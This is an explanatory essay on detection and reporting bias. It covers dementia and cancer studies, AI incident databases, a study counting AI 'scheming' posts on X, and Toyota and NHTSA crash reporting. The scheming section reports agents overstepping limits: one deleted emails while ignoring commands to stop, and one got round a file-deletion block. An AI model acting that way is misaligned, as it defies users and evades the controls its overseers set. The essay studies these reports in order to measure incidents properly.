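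Studies of dementia after cancer allow a comparison between records and regular examinations. *Risk of Alzheimer's disease or dementia following a cancer diagnosis* examined participants in person every two years and found no increased risk of dementia after an earlier cancer. *Cancer–Alzheimer inverse comorbidity from epidemiology to protein self-assembly* reports that dementia diagnoses in UK Biobank's records rose sharply in the first year after a cancer diagnosis. Detection bias predicts this difference, although examinations two years apart could obscure a short-lived rise.

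### The peak in the first year

As in the oestrogen dispute, an excess that appears early and then shrinks points to detection bias. In the first year after bleeding in the gut, the hazard ratio for dementia was 2.17 in UK Biobank and 2.56 in All of Us. Over the next four years it fell to 1.46 and 2.14. Most of the other conditions followed the same pattern. Diabetes is thought to damage the brain over many years, so a real effect of diabetes should grow with time.

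To estimate the size of the bias, Wang and colleagues divided each first-year ratio by the ratio for the whole follow-up. A real effect or a confounder that acts equally throughout would raise both ratios and cancel out. Across the seven conditions and two cohorts, first-year ratios averaged 1.60 times the overall ratios (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.22).

The individual results ranged from 0.74 to 3.53, and about 84% of the variation between them was more than chance would explain, so analysts can't use 1.60 to correct figures for other conditions. The figure also depends on the comparison used. Comparing the first year with the second gave 1.41, while comparing it with published studies, including the one on veterans, gave 2.02. If doctors keep finding more dementia in later years too, the overall ratio is also inflated, and 1.60 understates the bias in the first year.

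The estimate is too high if something else causes an early peak. Doctors may mistake temporary confusion for dementia after a fracture as well as after an infection. Early dementia can also lead to the fracture or infection, for example when a confused person falls and breaks an arm. *Assessment of common infections and incident dementia* followed almost a million people aged 65 or over and left out the first three months after an infection to avoid counting temporary confusion as dementia. The risk was still highest between three months and a year, and the paper suggests that undiagnosed dementia might have made infections more likely. An early peak is good evidence of detection bias only if reverse causation is unlikely and a real effect would take time to appear. A drug that causes allergic reactions, for instance, would do most of its harm soon after people start taking it.

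### Negative controls

A negative control is a feature or an outcome for which no causal link is plausible. If an association appears anyway, something other than causation must explain it.

The broken forearm is a negative control feature. It has to be related to dementia only through detection, which is doubtful if early dementia causes falls. It also has to change detection about as much as urinary infection does. In the year after a fracture, contact with the health system rose by 15% in UK Biobank and 28% in All of Us, relative to people without a fracture. In the same comparison for urinary infection, contact fell by 2% in UK Biobank and rose by 6% in All of Us. If more contact is what leads to diagnosis, using the fracture as the control would overstate the detection bias for urinary infection.

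Without a suitable control, researchers can mistake signs of detection bias for a biological effect. *Hospital-treated infectious diseases and the risk of dementia* found that bacterial and viral infections had similar associations with dementia, and concluded that inflammation in general was driving the disease. Detection bias would also produce similar associations, because any hospital stay gives doctors a chance to notice dementia. The paper's stronger evidence was that the association remained for infections more than ten years before the dementia.

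A negative control outcome is a harm that the feature cannot cause but that doctors would find by the same route. In Hemminki and colleagues' study of urinary stones, breast and lung cancer can serve as negative control outcomes. In the first year after a stone diagnosis, patients had 2.5 times the expected number of breast cancers and 2.9 times the expected number of lung cancers. A stone could hardly cause either so quickly. For kidney cancer, the ratio was 22.4, and 60% of those tumours were at an early stage, compared with 46% among all kidney cancer patients. This is consistent with scans finding tumours that had not yet caused symptoms.

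A higher rate of the control outcome does not prove detection bias, because a shared cause such as obesity can also raise it. A control outcome that is too easy to notice can hide the bias. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* criticises a comparison in which vaccinated children saw a doctor about seven times a year and unvaccinated children about twice. The vaccinated children had more recorded cases of common, mild conditions, but no more of rare, severe diseases such as cancer. Doctors are likely to diagnose a child's cancer even if the family seldom visits, but they may never hear about mild eczema. A researcher who used cancer as the control outcome would therefore find no excess and might wrongly conclude that detection was equal.

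### Comparing people with equal contact

The researchers in the vaccine comparison tried to correct for medical contact by including only children with at least one visit. This excluded children whom no doctor had seen, but it didn't correct for the difference between seven visits and two.

Wang and colleagues grouped people by how often they had seen a doctor in the year before the study. Frequent visitors should be less likely to have undiagnosed dementia, so fewer cases should come to light when they are diagnosed with a new condition. The estimated bias was 1.57 for frequent visitors and 1.70 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

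The increase in visits also seems too small to explain the early peak. UK Biobank participants had about seven contacts with the health system in the year before the study, so a 15% increase after a fracture means about one more. Each additional contact was associated with only a 3% higher rate of dementia diagnosis, far less than the 60% increase in the pooled estimate. A hospital visit for a fracture may be much more likely to lead to a dementia diagnosis than a routine appointment, but the investigators could not check this because they did not distinguish between types of visit. Unless that is the case, much of the early peak probably comes from temporary confusion or from dementia that was already causing illness.

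Comparing people with equal numbers of visits is fair only if a visit gives doctors the same chance to notice the harm in each group and the harm doesn't cause visits. Memory loss can send people to the doctor, and the comparison would then have the same selection bias as in the chatbot example, where harms were counted per conversation read.

### Does an excess that lasts five years rule out detection bias?

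In 2026, researchers disagreed about how to interpret an odds ratio that falls over time but stays above 1. *Cancer Association in Patients with Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* (Giordani, Pirtoli and colleagues, 2026) used Italian hospital records to compare 54,896 patients who had conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus with 301,126 people admitted for injury or poisoning. None had a recorded history of cancer. Compared with the injury and poisoning group, patients with the inflammatory diseases had 1.83 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis in the first year and 1.20 times the odds from the fifth year on. The investigators suggested that inflammation, rather than the drugs used to treat it, caused the cancers.

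Gumustepe and Gumustepe (2026) replied in *Interpreting the Early Cancer Peak in Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* that patients with these diseases have frequent scans and blood tests, while people with injuries may not. They added that hidden cancers can trigger immune disease. Dani (2019) reported an example from Sweden in *Oral Abstracts of scientific contributions to GCOM 2019*, where people who developed inflammatory muscle disease had 51% more cancers than others before that diagnosis.

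In *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E*, Giordani, Pirtoli and colleagues (2026) accepted that closer examination probably contributed to the early peak. But they argued that an excess caused by detection bias alone would disappear once doctors had found the backlog of hidden cancers, and this excess was still there in the fifth year.

Their argument works if doctors search once and find everything, but a backlog of hidden cancers can take years to clear. Suppose cancers are equally common in two groups and stay hidden for five years on average before symptoms reveal them. One group then starts regular examinations, which continue every year and double the rate at which doctors find hidden cancers. Diagnoses in that group double at first. As the number of hidden cancers falls, the ratio of diagnoses between the groups slowly returns towards 1.

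| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian patients, odds ratio | 1.83 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| Invented example with no real effect | 1.82 | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.17 |

The invented figures all lie within the Italian study's confidence intervals, but the assumptions were chosen to give a close match. The match shows that an excess in the fifth year does not rule out detection bias, but it does not show that detection bias caused the Italian pattern. Gumustepe and Gumustepe proposed leaving out cancers from the first 12 to 24 months, but in the example this would still leave a false excess of 37% in the third year.

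If the extra examinations stopped after the first year, the ratio in the example would drop to about 0.84, because doctors would already have found some of the cancers due to appear later. If the examinations continued, the ratio would be about 1.02 by the tenth year. Detection bias can keep the ratio well above 1 indefinitely only if the examinations also find cancers that would otherwise never have been found. With two such cancers for every ten others, the ratio would settle at 1.2.

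Other details of the Italian data give mixed evidence. Gumustepe and Gumustepe pointed out that many patients had been diagnosed up to five years before the hospital stay at which follow-up began. Doctors may therefore have already found some of the backlog of undetected cancers, which makes a large early peak from surveillance less likely. The excess was clear for lung cancer (1.74) and for leukaemia and lymphoma (1.98), but not for breast cancer (1.10, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.25). If patients had received more examinations of every kind, doctors should have found more breast cancers too, but extra chest scans and blood tests could produce this pattern. Smoking, which the records did not include, could also explain some of the lung cancers. The excess probably has several causes, and its persistence does not show how much of it is due to inflammation.

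The excess after urinary stones lasted even longer. Hemminki and colleagues found 4.7 times the expected number of cancers in the first year, 1.31 times in years one to nine, and 1.24 times after that. Their counts imply that slightly more than half of the excess cancers came after the first year, because the later period was much longer.

Repeat visits for stones may have kept patients under closer watch, making their cancers more likely to be found. In a subset of patients, those with no later outpatient visit for stones had 13% more cancers than expected, while those with at least one visit had no excess. Continuing surveillance should produce the opposite pattern. The test is weak because the data left out visits to family doctors, but it makes shared causes such as obesity a more likely explanation for the lasting excess.

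Long-term medical care does not always produce a lasting excess of diagnoses. People with type 1 diabetes need treatment for life, yet in a study of 6.5 million Danes, *Diabetes and tumor risk*, Skovbjerg, Antvorskov and colleagues (2026) found adjusted ratios of only 1.01 to 1.02 for all tumours combined. An increase appeared when they excluded skin tumours. They also adjusted for the use of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs. People who take these drugs see doctors more often, so the adjustment may have removed part of any surveillance effect.

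### How unequal would detection have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how large a bias would have to be to explain a result. By VanderWeele and Li's rule, detection alone can explain the ratio of 1.85 for dementia after urinary infection in UK Biobank only if the sensitivity ratio or the false-positive ratio is at least 1.85. If doctors diagnose half of the dementia among people without an infection and make no false diagnoses, the 1/s limit means that better detection could at most double the ratio. Doubling is enough to explain 1.85, but the ratio of 2.32 in All of Us would still imply a real ratio of at least 1.16. If doctors also mistake temporary confusion for dementia more often after an infection, even the ratio of 2.32 could occur without any real increase in dementia.

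The limit is easy to misapply to a short period, because s is then the share of existing cancers that doctors find within that period, not the share they eventually find. For better detection alone to explain the ratio of 4.7 in the first year after a stone, doctors must miss 79% of existing cancers in everyone else during that year. This can be true even though most cancers eventually cause symptoms. If scans can show a tumour four years before it causes symptoms, about five years' worth of tumours are present during any year, and ordinary care finds only a fifth of them in that year.

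Simulation can account for when patients are tested. *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* studied how often patients in ordinary care had the blood tests that show whether their disease has progressed. The most common gap between tests was 28 days, but gaps varied far more than in a trial. The study simulated test schedules with that variation and shifted each patient's true date of progression to fit them. This method requires realistic schedules, which would be hard to specify for dementia because people in ordinary care have no regular tests for it.

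Detection bias also usually occurs alongside other biases. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the method to several biases at once. If unequal detection inflates a ratio by a factor of 1.5 and confounding inflates it by 1.25, together they can produce a ratio of 1.875 when there is no real effect. An analyst who tested each bias separately might wrongly conclude that bias could not explain an observed ratio of 1.85.

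The result can depend heavily on the detection rates the analyst assumes. In Sharvit and Mandel's model, where the feature is a recorded history of the same harm, a true ratio of 3 appears as 14.4 when detection is moderately unequal and 48.7 when it is strongly unequal. Wang and colleagues recommend that studies based on medical records also test participants' mental abilities periodically. Comparing those tests with the records would show how often doctors miss dementia in each group.

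## Did AI incidents multiply, or did more people look for them?

In 2007 the maker of a thyroid tablet used across New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients but kept the hormone the same. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) reports that the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy press and television coverage, it received more than 1,400. The yearly rate of reports rose about 2,000-fold, which is unlikely to reflect an equal rise in harm because the active ingredient had not changed.

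Publicity about a suspected side effect makes people more likely to report it, an effect drug-safety researchers call notoriety bias. Some of the New Zealand patients probably did feel worse, because the new tablet suited them less well or because they expected to feel worse. But the number of reports can't be used to estimate how many patients this affected.

Counts of AI incidents are open to the same bias, because most of them come from news stories and social media posts.

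### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of news reports about harm or near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit an article, and editors review the submissions and group articles about the same event into one incident. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and has editors review them. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically, and its count includes hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

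Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found about 1,200 on 13 October the same year. The database therefore gained about 34 entries a month between those dates, compared with 19 incidents a month in 2024. The two rates are not quite comparable, because some of the new entries describe events from earlier years.

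The number of entries also doesn't measure the amount of harm, because one entry can cover a single victim or hundreds, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of conversations rose far more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 entries included safety tests and a statement by OpenAI about its users, so part of the increase may have come from people measuring the problem for the first time.

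Most harms probably never reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm and realise that an AI system was involved. A person turned down for a job by screening software may never learn that software was involved. Whoever does notice has to tell someone, and programmers often can't because their employers' work is confidential. A journalist then has to find the story surprising enough to publish, and someone has to submit the article to the database. Richards and colleagues think people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media. Almost all the articles they do submit are in English, so a country whose newspapers publish in another language will seem to have few incidents.

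False or doubtful cases can also enter an incident database. Richards and colleagues describe an incident at a New Jersey high school, where students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates. Police could not recover any of the images. The case may well be real, and some students and staff said they had seen the images, but the database entry is based on news reports of what people said.

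### Who does the submitting?

A handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports to the AIID, while most submitters have sent only one. The most active are current or former editors. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The database contains seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suggest that this number may reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

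Richards and colleagues listed 16 big technology brands, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla, and found that at least one of them was a developer or deployer in 35% of incidents. Where the same organisation had both built and deployed the system, the share was 68%. These companies have so many users that they would have many incidents even if their products were unusually safe. Their fame also makes their failures more newsworthy than the same failures at an unknown firm.

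The database can also create some of the publicity it depends on. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2026 an AIID blog post called fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story about industrial-scale deepfake fraud, with a headline that called the post a study. Such a story can prompt more victims to come forward and more journalists to cover them, and their articles may then enter the database. Sharvit and Mandel described the same kind of loop in family histories of prostate cancer, where each diagnosis leads to more screening.

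The databases are still useful for research that doesn't require a representative sample, such as Richards and colleagues' use of the AIID to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. But the AIID is a poor guide to trends. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found that its monthly counts barely followed the crash reports California requires companies to file (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match).

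### Three reasons for a rising count

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI systems, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report it. Between any two periods,

growth in recorded incidents = growth in use × growth in harm per use × growth in the share of harms recorded.

The last factor is the sensitivity ratio from earlier sections, comparing two periods instead of two groups. Suppose use doubles, harm per use stays the same, and the share of harms recorded rises from 2% to 5%. The count then rises fivefold, although total harm has only doubled and the systems are no more dangerous to use than before.

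The 1/s limit is very loose here. If a database records 2% of harms in the first year, better recording alone could multiply its count by up to 50. Nobody knows what share the AI databases record, but it is probably small, given the losses at each stage. A change in attention could therefore easily produce a 56% increase in one year.

### Nearly five times as many scheming incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to measure a trend in AI "scheming" without relying on journalists. AI safety researchers say an AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues a goal that its users or developers did not intend. Laboratory tests had produced examples, but critics objected that the tests were artificial, so the three researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for cases from ordinary use.

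The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word connected with scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. This first screen was deliberately generous, and many of the remaining posts contain no transcript, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 for how good its evidence was. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

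Many of the incidents involved agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running commands and editing files. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, a coding assistant found it was not allowed to delete some files and deleted them another way. The count is broader than scheming in the strict sense, because it includes misbehaviour without secrecy and secrecy without other misbehaviour. The researchers gave about three quarters of the incidents the lowest qualifying score, which they used when the evidence was partial, its credibility was doubtful or the behaviour was minor.

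Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were simply talking about the subject more, they compared this increase with two other increases.

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

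There were 2.9 times as many incidents per screened post in the last month as in the first. If the only change had been more interest in AI misbehaviour or more users on X, all three rows should have grown by about the same factor. The comparison also allows for a general increase in posts with pictures, because every post in the collection needed an image or a link.

The trend is far too strong to be chance. The researchers estimated that incidents grew by 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post. However, a bias that grew steadily over the five months would give the same result.

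### What the comparison with other posts leaves out

The most obvious omission is the use of agents, which can do things like delete files that a chatbot that only answers questions can't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases of agents or more capable models during the study, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, in November 2025, but they have no figures for how many people used them. If the use of agents grew about fivefold while other uses of AI grew in line with general discussion of AI, that alone could explain why incidents rose 4.9-fold and screened posts only 1.7-fold, even if each agent was no more likely to misbehave in March than in October.

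People may also have become more willing to share this kind of evidence. Fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. The rest included jokes, advertisements, political complaints and ordinary mistakes, so the 1.7-fold increase mostly measures how much people posted about other things. If programmers began sharing screenshots of disobedient agents three times as often, the total number of screened posts would hardly change.

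The screened posts are a kind of negative control outcome, but people don't come across them the same way they come across the harm being studied. Childhood cancer has the same weakness as a control in the vaccine comparison. A better control would be screenshots of ordinary, harmless mistakes by the same agents. If those had also become five times as common, the most likely explanations would be more users or more sharing. The scoring step already separated ordinary errors from suspicious behaviour, so the researchers could probably make this comparison with the data they have.

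Of the 895 high-scoring posts, 112 were about an agent deleting emails, and all 112 appeared within 17 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged these posts into a single incident, which stops the repetition from inflating the count. But merging doesn't correct for people who read the story, remembered something similar and posted their own screenshot, much as the New Zealand patients reported symptoms after seeing the news.

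Changes to the search terms could also create a trend. The paper describes a single list and mentions no changes, but the list names products that appeared only during the study, such as OpenClaw and Google's coding tool Antigravity. Someone writing the list in October would not have known to include them, so the search may have found recent cases more reliably than early ones. The effect is probably small, because the list also includes general terms such as "AI" and "chatbot".

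Mistakes by the scoring model could create a false increase only if the rate of mistakes rose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. The researchers picked the 52 posts used in this test, so it can't show how often the model wrongly accepts a post among the 183,420. But if it did so at a steady rate, the true increase would be larger than 4.9 times. For example, if it wrongly accepted one screened post in 1,000, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last would be false, and the real ones would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. The rate could rise if, for instance, the log of an agent's actions looks more sinister than a chat that contains the same error.

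The dates are another weakness because they show when people posted, not when the events happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the larger groups of merged posts by hand and split one group, about the coding service Replit, into five incidents. By their own descriptions, one of the five posts was a round-up of failures by several products, and two were later reports of events that other posts in the group had already covered. The earliest post was about a company's deleted database, apparently the same loss that *Fortune* had reported in July 2025, three months before the study began. A few such errors cannot explain a fivefold increase, but they show that a post from October may describe a summer event.

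The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the rise could reflect a greater tendency among agents to scheme, but also wider deployment, heavier use of each agent or changes in what people report. They note that X users are disproportionately technology professionals and that some screenshots may be fake. They also say it is hard to tell an agent that pursues its own goal from one that has misunderstood its instructions. The more severe harms they found, such as deleted databases, could be the result of misunderstood instructions.

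The true number of such events is almost certainly higher than 698. Many users never post, and the study misses cases where a system successfully hides its actions, because the user has nothing to screenshot. If models became better at concealment, the count could fall even as secretive behaviour became more common.

The number of agents at work very probably grew over those five months, so some of the increase in incidents is likely to be real. The study gives much weaker evidence that any given agent became more likely to misbehave.

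### When one company's disclosure leads others to search

Some incidents leave traces only in a developer's records. If an agent enters another organisation's computer system during a test, for example, the victim may not notice, and the logs that would reveal it belong to the developer. The public then learns of the incident only if the developer searches its logs and publishes what it finds.

Companies have rarely volunteered such information to the AIID. Its editors began labelling reports as responses in 2023, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this label and found that only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a company. If companies start to search their records and announce the results, the number of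 known incidents can therefore jump even if the systems behave as they did before.

Reported incidents are likely to jump at several companies around the same time, because one company's announcement gives the others a reason to look. In the following invented example, agents at each of four companies enter outside systems twice between January and June.

| | When it happened | Why the company searched | When it was announced |
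|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | February and May | A victim complained in July | July |
| Company B | January and April | Company A's announcement | August |
| Company C | March and June | Company A's announcement | August |
| Company D | February and June | Company A's announcement | August |

One or two intrusions happened in every month from January to June, but no announcements came until July, and then there were eight in two months. Someone who counts by announcement date may conclude that agents suddenly became dangerous in July. So the first thing to establish about a cluster of disclosures is when each event happened, when the company discovered it and what prompted the company to look.

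Counting incidents by the date they occurred can still mislead. Companies often delete old logs, so a search in August will find more incidents from June than from the previous autumn, and incidents will appear to rise until the date of the search. Monitoring may also have improved over that period, in which case recent events leave more evidence than older ones.

The cases found because of another company's announcement can be more informative about frequency than the first case. Company A searched because a victim had complained about its agent. Companies B, C and D searched without complaints about their own agents, so finding intrusions at all three would suggest that such intrusions are common among similar companies.

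That inference fails if companies announce only what they find. Suppose another nine companies searched their logs, found nothing and kept quiet. The true result would be three out of 12, but the public would know only about the three. Estimating a rate requires the results of every search, including those that found nothing, and the amount of activity each search covered. Two intrusions in 1,000 test runs would be much more alarming than two in ten million. Without those figures, the announcements give a minimum number of events and show that companies had previously missed some of them.

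Legal duties to report will also cause jumps in incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues describe rules in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York that require some AI companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. The American laws cover only a few developers and very severe events, and they do not require the reports to be public. If reports made under such a duty are included in published figures, an increase that starts on the day the duty takes effect is reason to suspect that only the reporting has changed.

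### Dividing by use

The simplest correction for growing use is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this ratio. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and checks which grew faster. If harm grew faster than exposure, harm per use has risen.

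For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people use them or for what, so analysts have to estimate usage from surveys, census figures and other partial evidence. Mengesha and colleagues grade the quality of each estimate. If even experts can't narrow a figure to within a factor of 100, they recommend not classifying the trend at all. This rule is sensible because missing data can easily look like an absence of harm.

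Abraham and colleagues faced this problem with deepfakes, which anonymous people make with free software. They measured exposure by stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects they like. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

The trend in deepfake risk depends on the denominator. The AIID recorded 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025, and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest rate in the data. After the adjustments, the rate was well above the historical average in the first period and close to it in the second. Monthly incidents had roughly doubled, but the estimated risk had fallen because the index of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the incidents.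 Stars may be a poor measure of deepfake production, since a star shows that a programmer liked a project, and one person who never gives stars can produce thousands of fake videos.

Even with a perfect measure of use, incident counts would still depend on the third factor, the share of harms recorded. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because a stable bias affects both periods equally. But the share recorded is least likely to be stable for harms recently in the news, which are often the ones people most want to track.

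### Allowing for late reports

Recent months look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not been added to the database yet. Epidemiologists correct for this kind of delay with a method called nowcasting. They measure how long past cases took to be reported and scale up the latest counts accordingly. If only a fifth of a month's cases are normally reported by the end of that month, they multiply that first count by five.

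Abraham and colleagues adjusted their counts of deepfake incidents for delays in discovery. Before 2019, years could pass between an incident and its discovery. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% were discovered within four months. They therefore scaled up only the last four months of data, by a factor of up to five for the most recent month.

Publicity can distort this correction as well. Suppose a scandal leads people to submit incidents faster, so that two fifths of a month's cases arrive by the end of the month instead of one fifth. Multiplying by five then gives twice the true number, which looks like an increase in incidents even if there was none. Nowcasting also estimates only the incidents that somebody will eventually report, so it misses the harms that nobody ever reports, which are probably the majority.

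### Can search interest stand in for attention?

To try to remove the effect of publicity, Abraham and colleagues included Google's monthly index of searches for "deepfake" (scaled from 0 to 100) in a statistical model of the number of incidents, along with time and the index of GitHub stars. A rise of about 24 points in the search index was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with both no effect of attention and a very large one.

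They then treated the incidents that the model did not predict as a sign of real risk. This is reasonable if searches measure only how closely people are watching. But some people search for "deepfake" because they want to make one, and their searches contribute to the harm. Others search because a deepfake has just hurt someone, so the incident causes the searches. In January 2024, for example, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and Abraham and colleagues mention the enormous spike in attention that followed.

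When real harm causes the attention, adjusting for attention removes part of what the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose the number of harmful deepfakes doubles, and searches double because people notice. A model that attributes the extra incidents to the extra searches will show no change. The same objection applies to the comparison in *Scheming in the wild*. If people posted 1.7 times as much about misbehaving AI because AI was misbehaving more, dividing by 1.7 is a mistake, and the original figure of 4.9 is closer to the truth than the adjusted 2.9.

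In December 2019 Facebook launched a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, and the adjusted risk rose sharply over the next three months. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the competition led people to discover more deepfakes. But the AIID was recording only about one deepfake incident every five months at the time, so a single extra report could have produced the rise.

The dates of the events can better separate the two explanations. If a news story mainly prompts people to dig up old cases, many of the incidents reported after it should have happened before it, whereas if harm is increasing, most should be new. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could try this around the 17 days in which the deleted emails were in the news, by finding out when each of the other events took place. The test would be biased towards new events, because people forget old ones and lose the evidence,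 and it would miss the effect of a story that makes people watch their agents more closely from then on. But a sudden change in the agents would not easily explain a wave of reports about agents that had misbehaved months earlier.

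## Do products with more recorded failures fail more often?

In August 2009 an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus sped up and would not stop. One of them had called emergency services from the car, and broadcasters played the recording across the United States. Investigators concluded that a floor mat made for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. That autumn Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because of their floor mats, and in January 2010 it recalled millions more because their pedals could stick.

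Many people suspected the electronic throttle instead. In older cars, a cable connects the pedal to the engine. With an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens, so a software or circuit fault could in principle make a car accelerate by itself.

By mid-February 2010, people complaining to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had blamed sudden acceleration in Toyotas for 34 deaths since 2000. Thirteen of those deaths came from complaints filed in the previous three weeks, some about crashes as far back as 2005. By May the total had reached 89. Publicity was clearly prompting people to report old cases, the same notoriety bias seen with the New Zealand thyroid tablets, but those cases could still be genuine.

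Another reason for suspecting the electronic throttle was a November 2009 report in the *Los Angeles Times* that complaints of sudden acceleration had risen more than fivefold for some models after Toyota fitted it. However, a new throttle could arrive with a redesigned car, which might also have different pedals and a different floor. Comparing model years can't separate the effects of these changes.

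### What NASA tested and what critics replied

Counting complaints more carefully could not show whether the cars had a fault, so NHTSA asked NASA to look for one that could make them accelerate. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software, examined the circuits and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation. They reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain the complaints of dangerous acceleration. They did find tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal, in some pedal sensors. A whisker could cause a short circuit and, combined with a second, very specific fault, open the throttle without setting off a warning. The engineers saw no sign in the repair data that this was happening on the road.

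NHTSA also read the event recorders of several dozen crashed Toyotas. In most of the usable cases, the recorder showed no braking, which suggests that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

Critics replied that the recorders relied on the same electronics that were under suspicion. NASA warned that failing to find a fault in such a complex system did not clear it. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a crash that killed a passenger in a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied the code for much longer than NASA. He testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the car's safeguards would not reliably catch this. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the memory was protected against such errors.

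Barr's testimony shows that the electronics could have been a cause, but not how often they were, if ever. The surge in complaints is poor evidence of an electronic defect because it followed the news so closely. Some of the harm was real, though, and dismissing the complaints as a product of publicity would have meant missing two dangerous defects, the floor mats and the sticking pedals. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public about them.

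### What makers must report

Cars with newer driving systems can report some crashes automatically. Since 2021 NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes under a standing order, which it last amended in 2025. The order covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all the driving under at least some conditions.

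Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The table shows which of these crashes companies must report.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes |
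| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Only before 16 June 2025 | Yes |
| Only property damage | No | Before 16 June 2025, any damage; since then, damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A scrape against a bollard can therefore enter the data if the car is a driverless taxi, but not if it has a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that companies will report 5,425 crashes a year with automated driving systems and 3,704 with Level 2 systems, although Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles. About 2,600 of the 5,425 would be less serious crashes that companies have to report only for automated systems. The estimate for automated systems may be too high, since Wiacek (2026) had only 1,493 separate crashes to analyse in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash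 Movement and Crash Type*.

The 2025 amendment also makes it harder to follow trends. It excluded from reporting many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, and it largely ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. Either change could lower the number of reports without making any car safer.

### Why good telemetry produces more reports

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a customer's unverified complaint, but the order doesn't require companies to look for crashes. The number of crashes a company reports therefore depends on how it learns about them.

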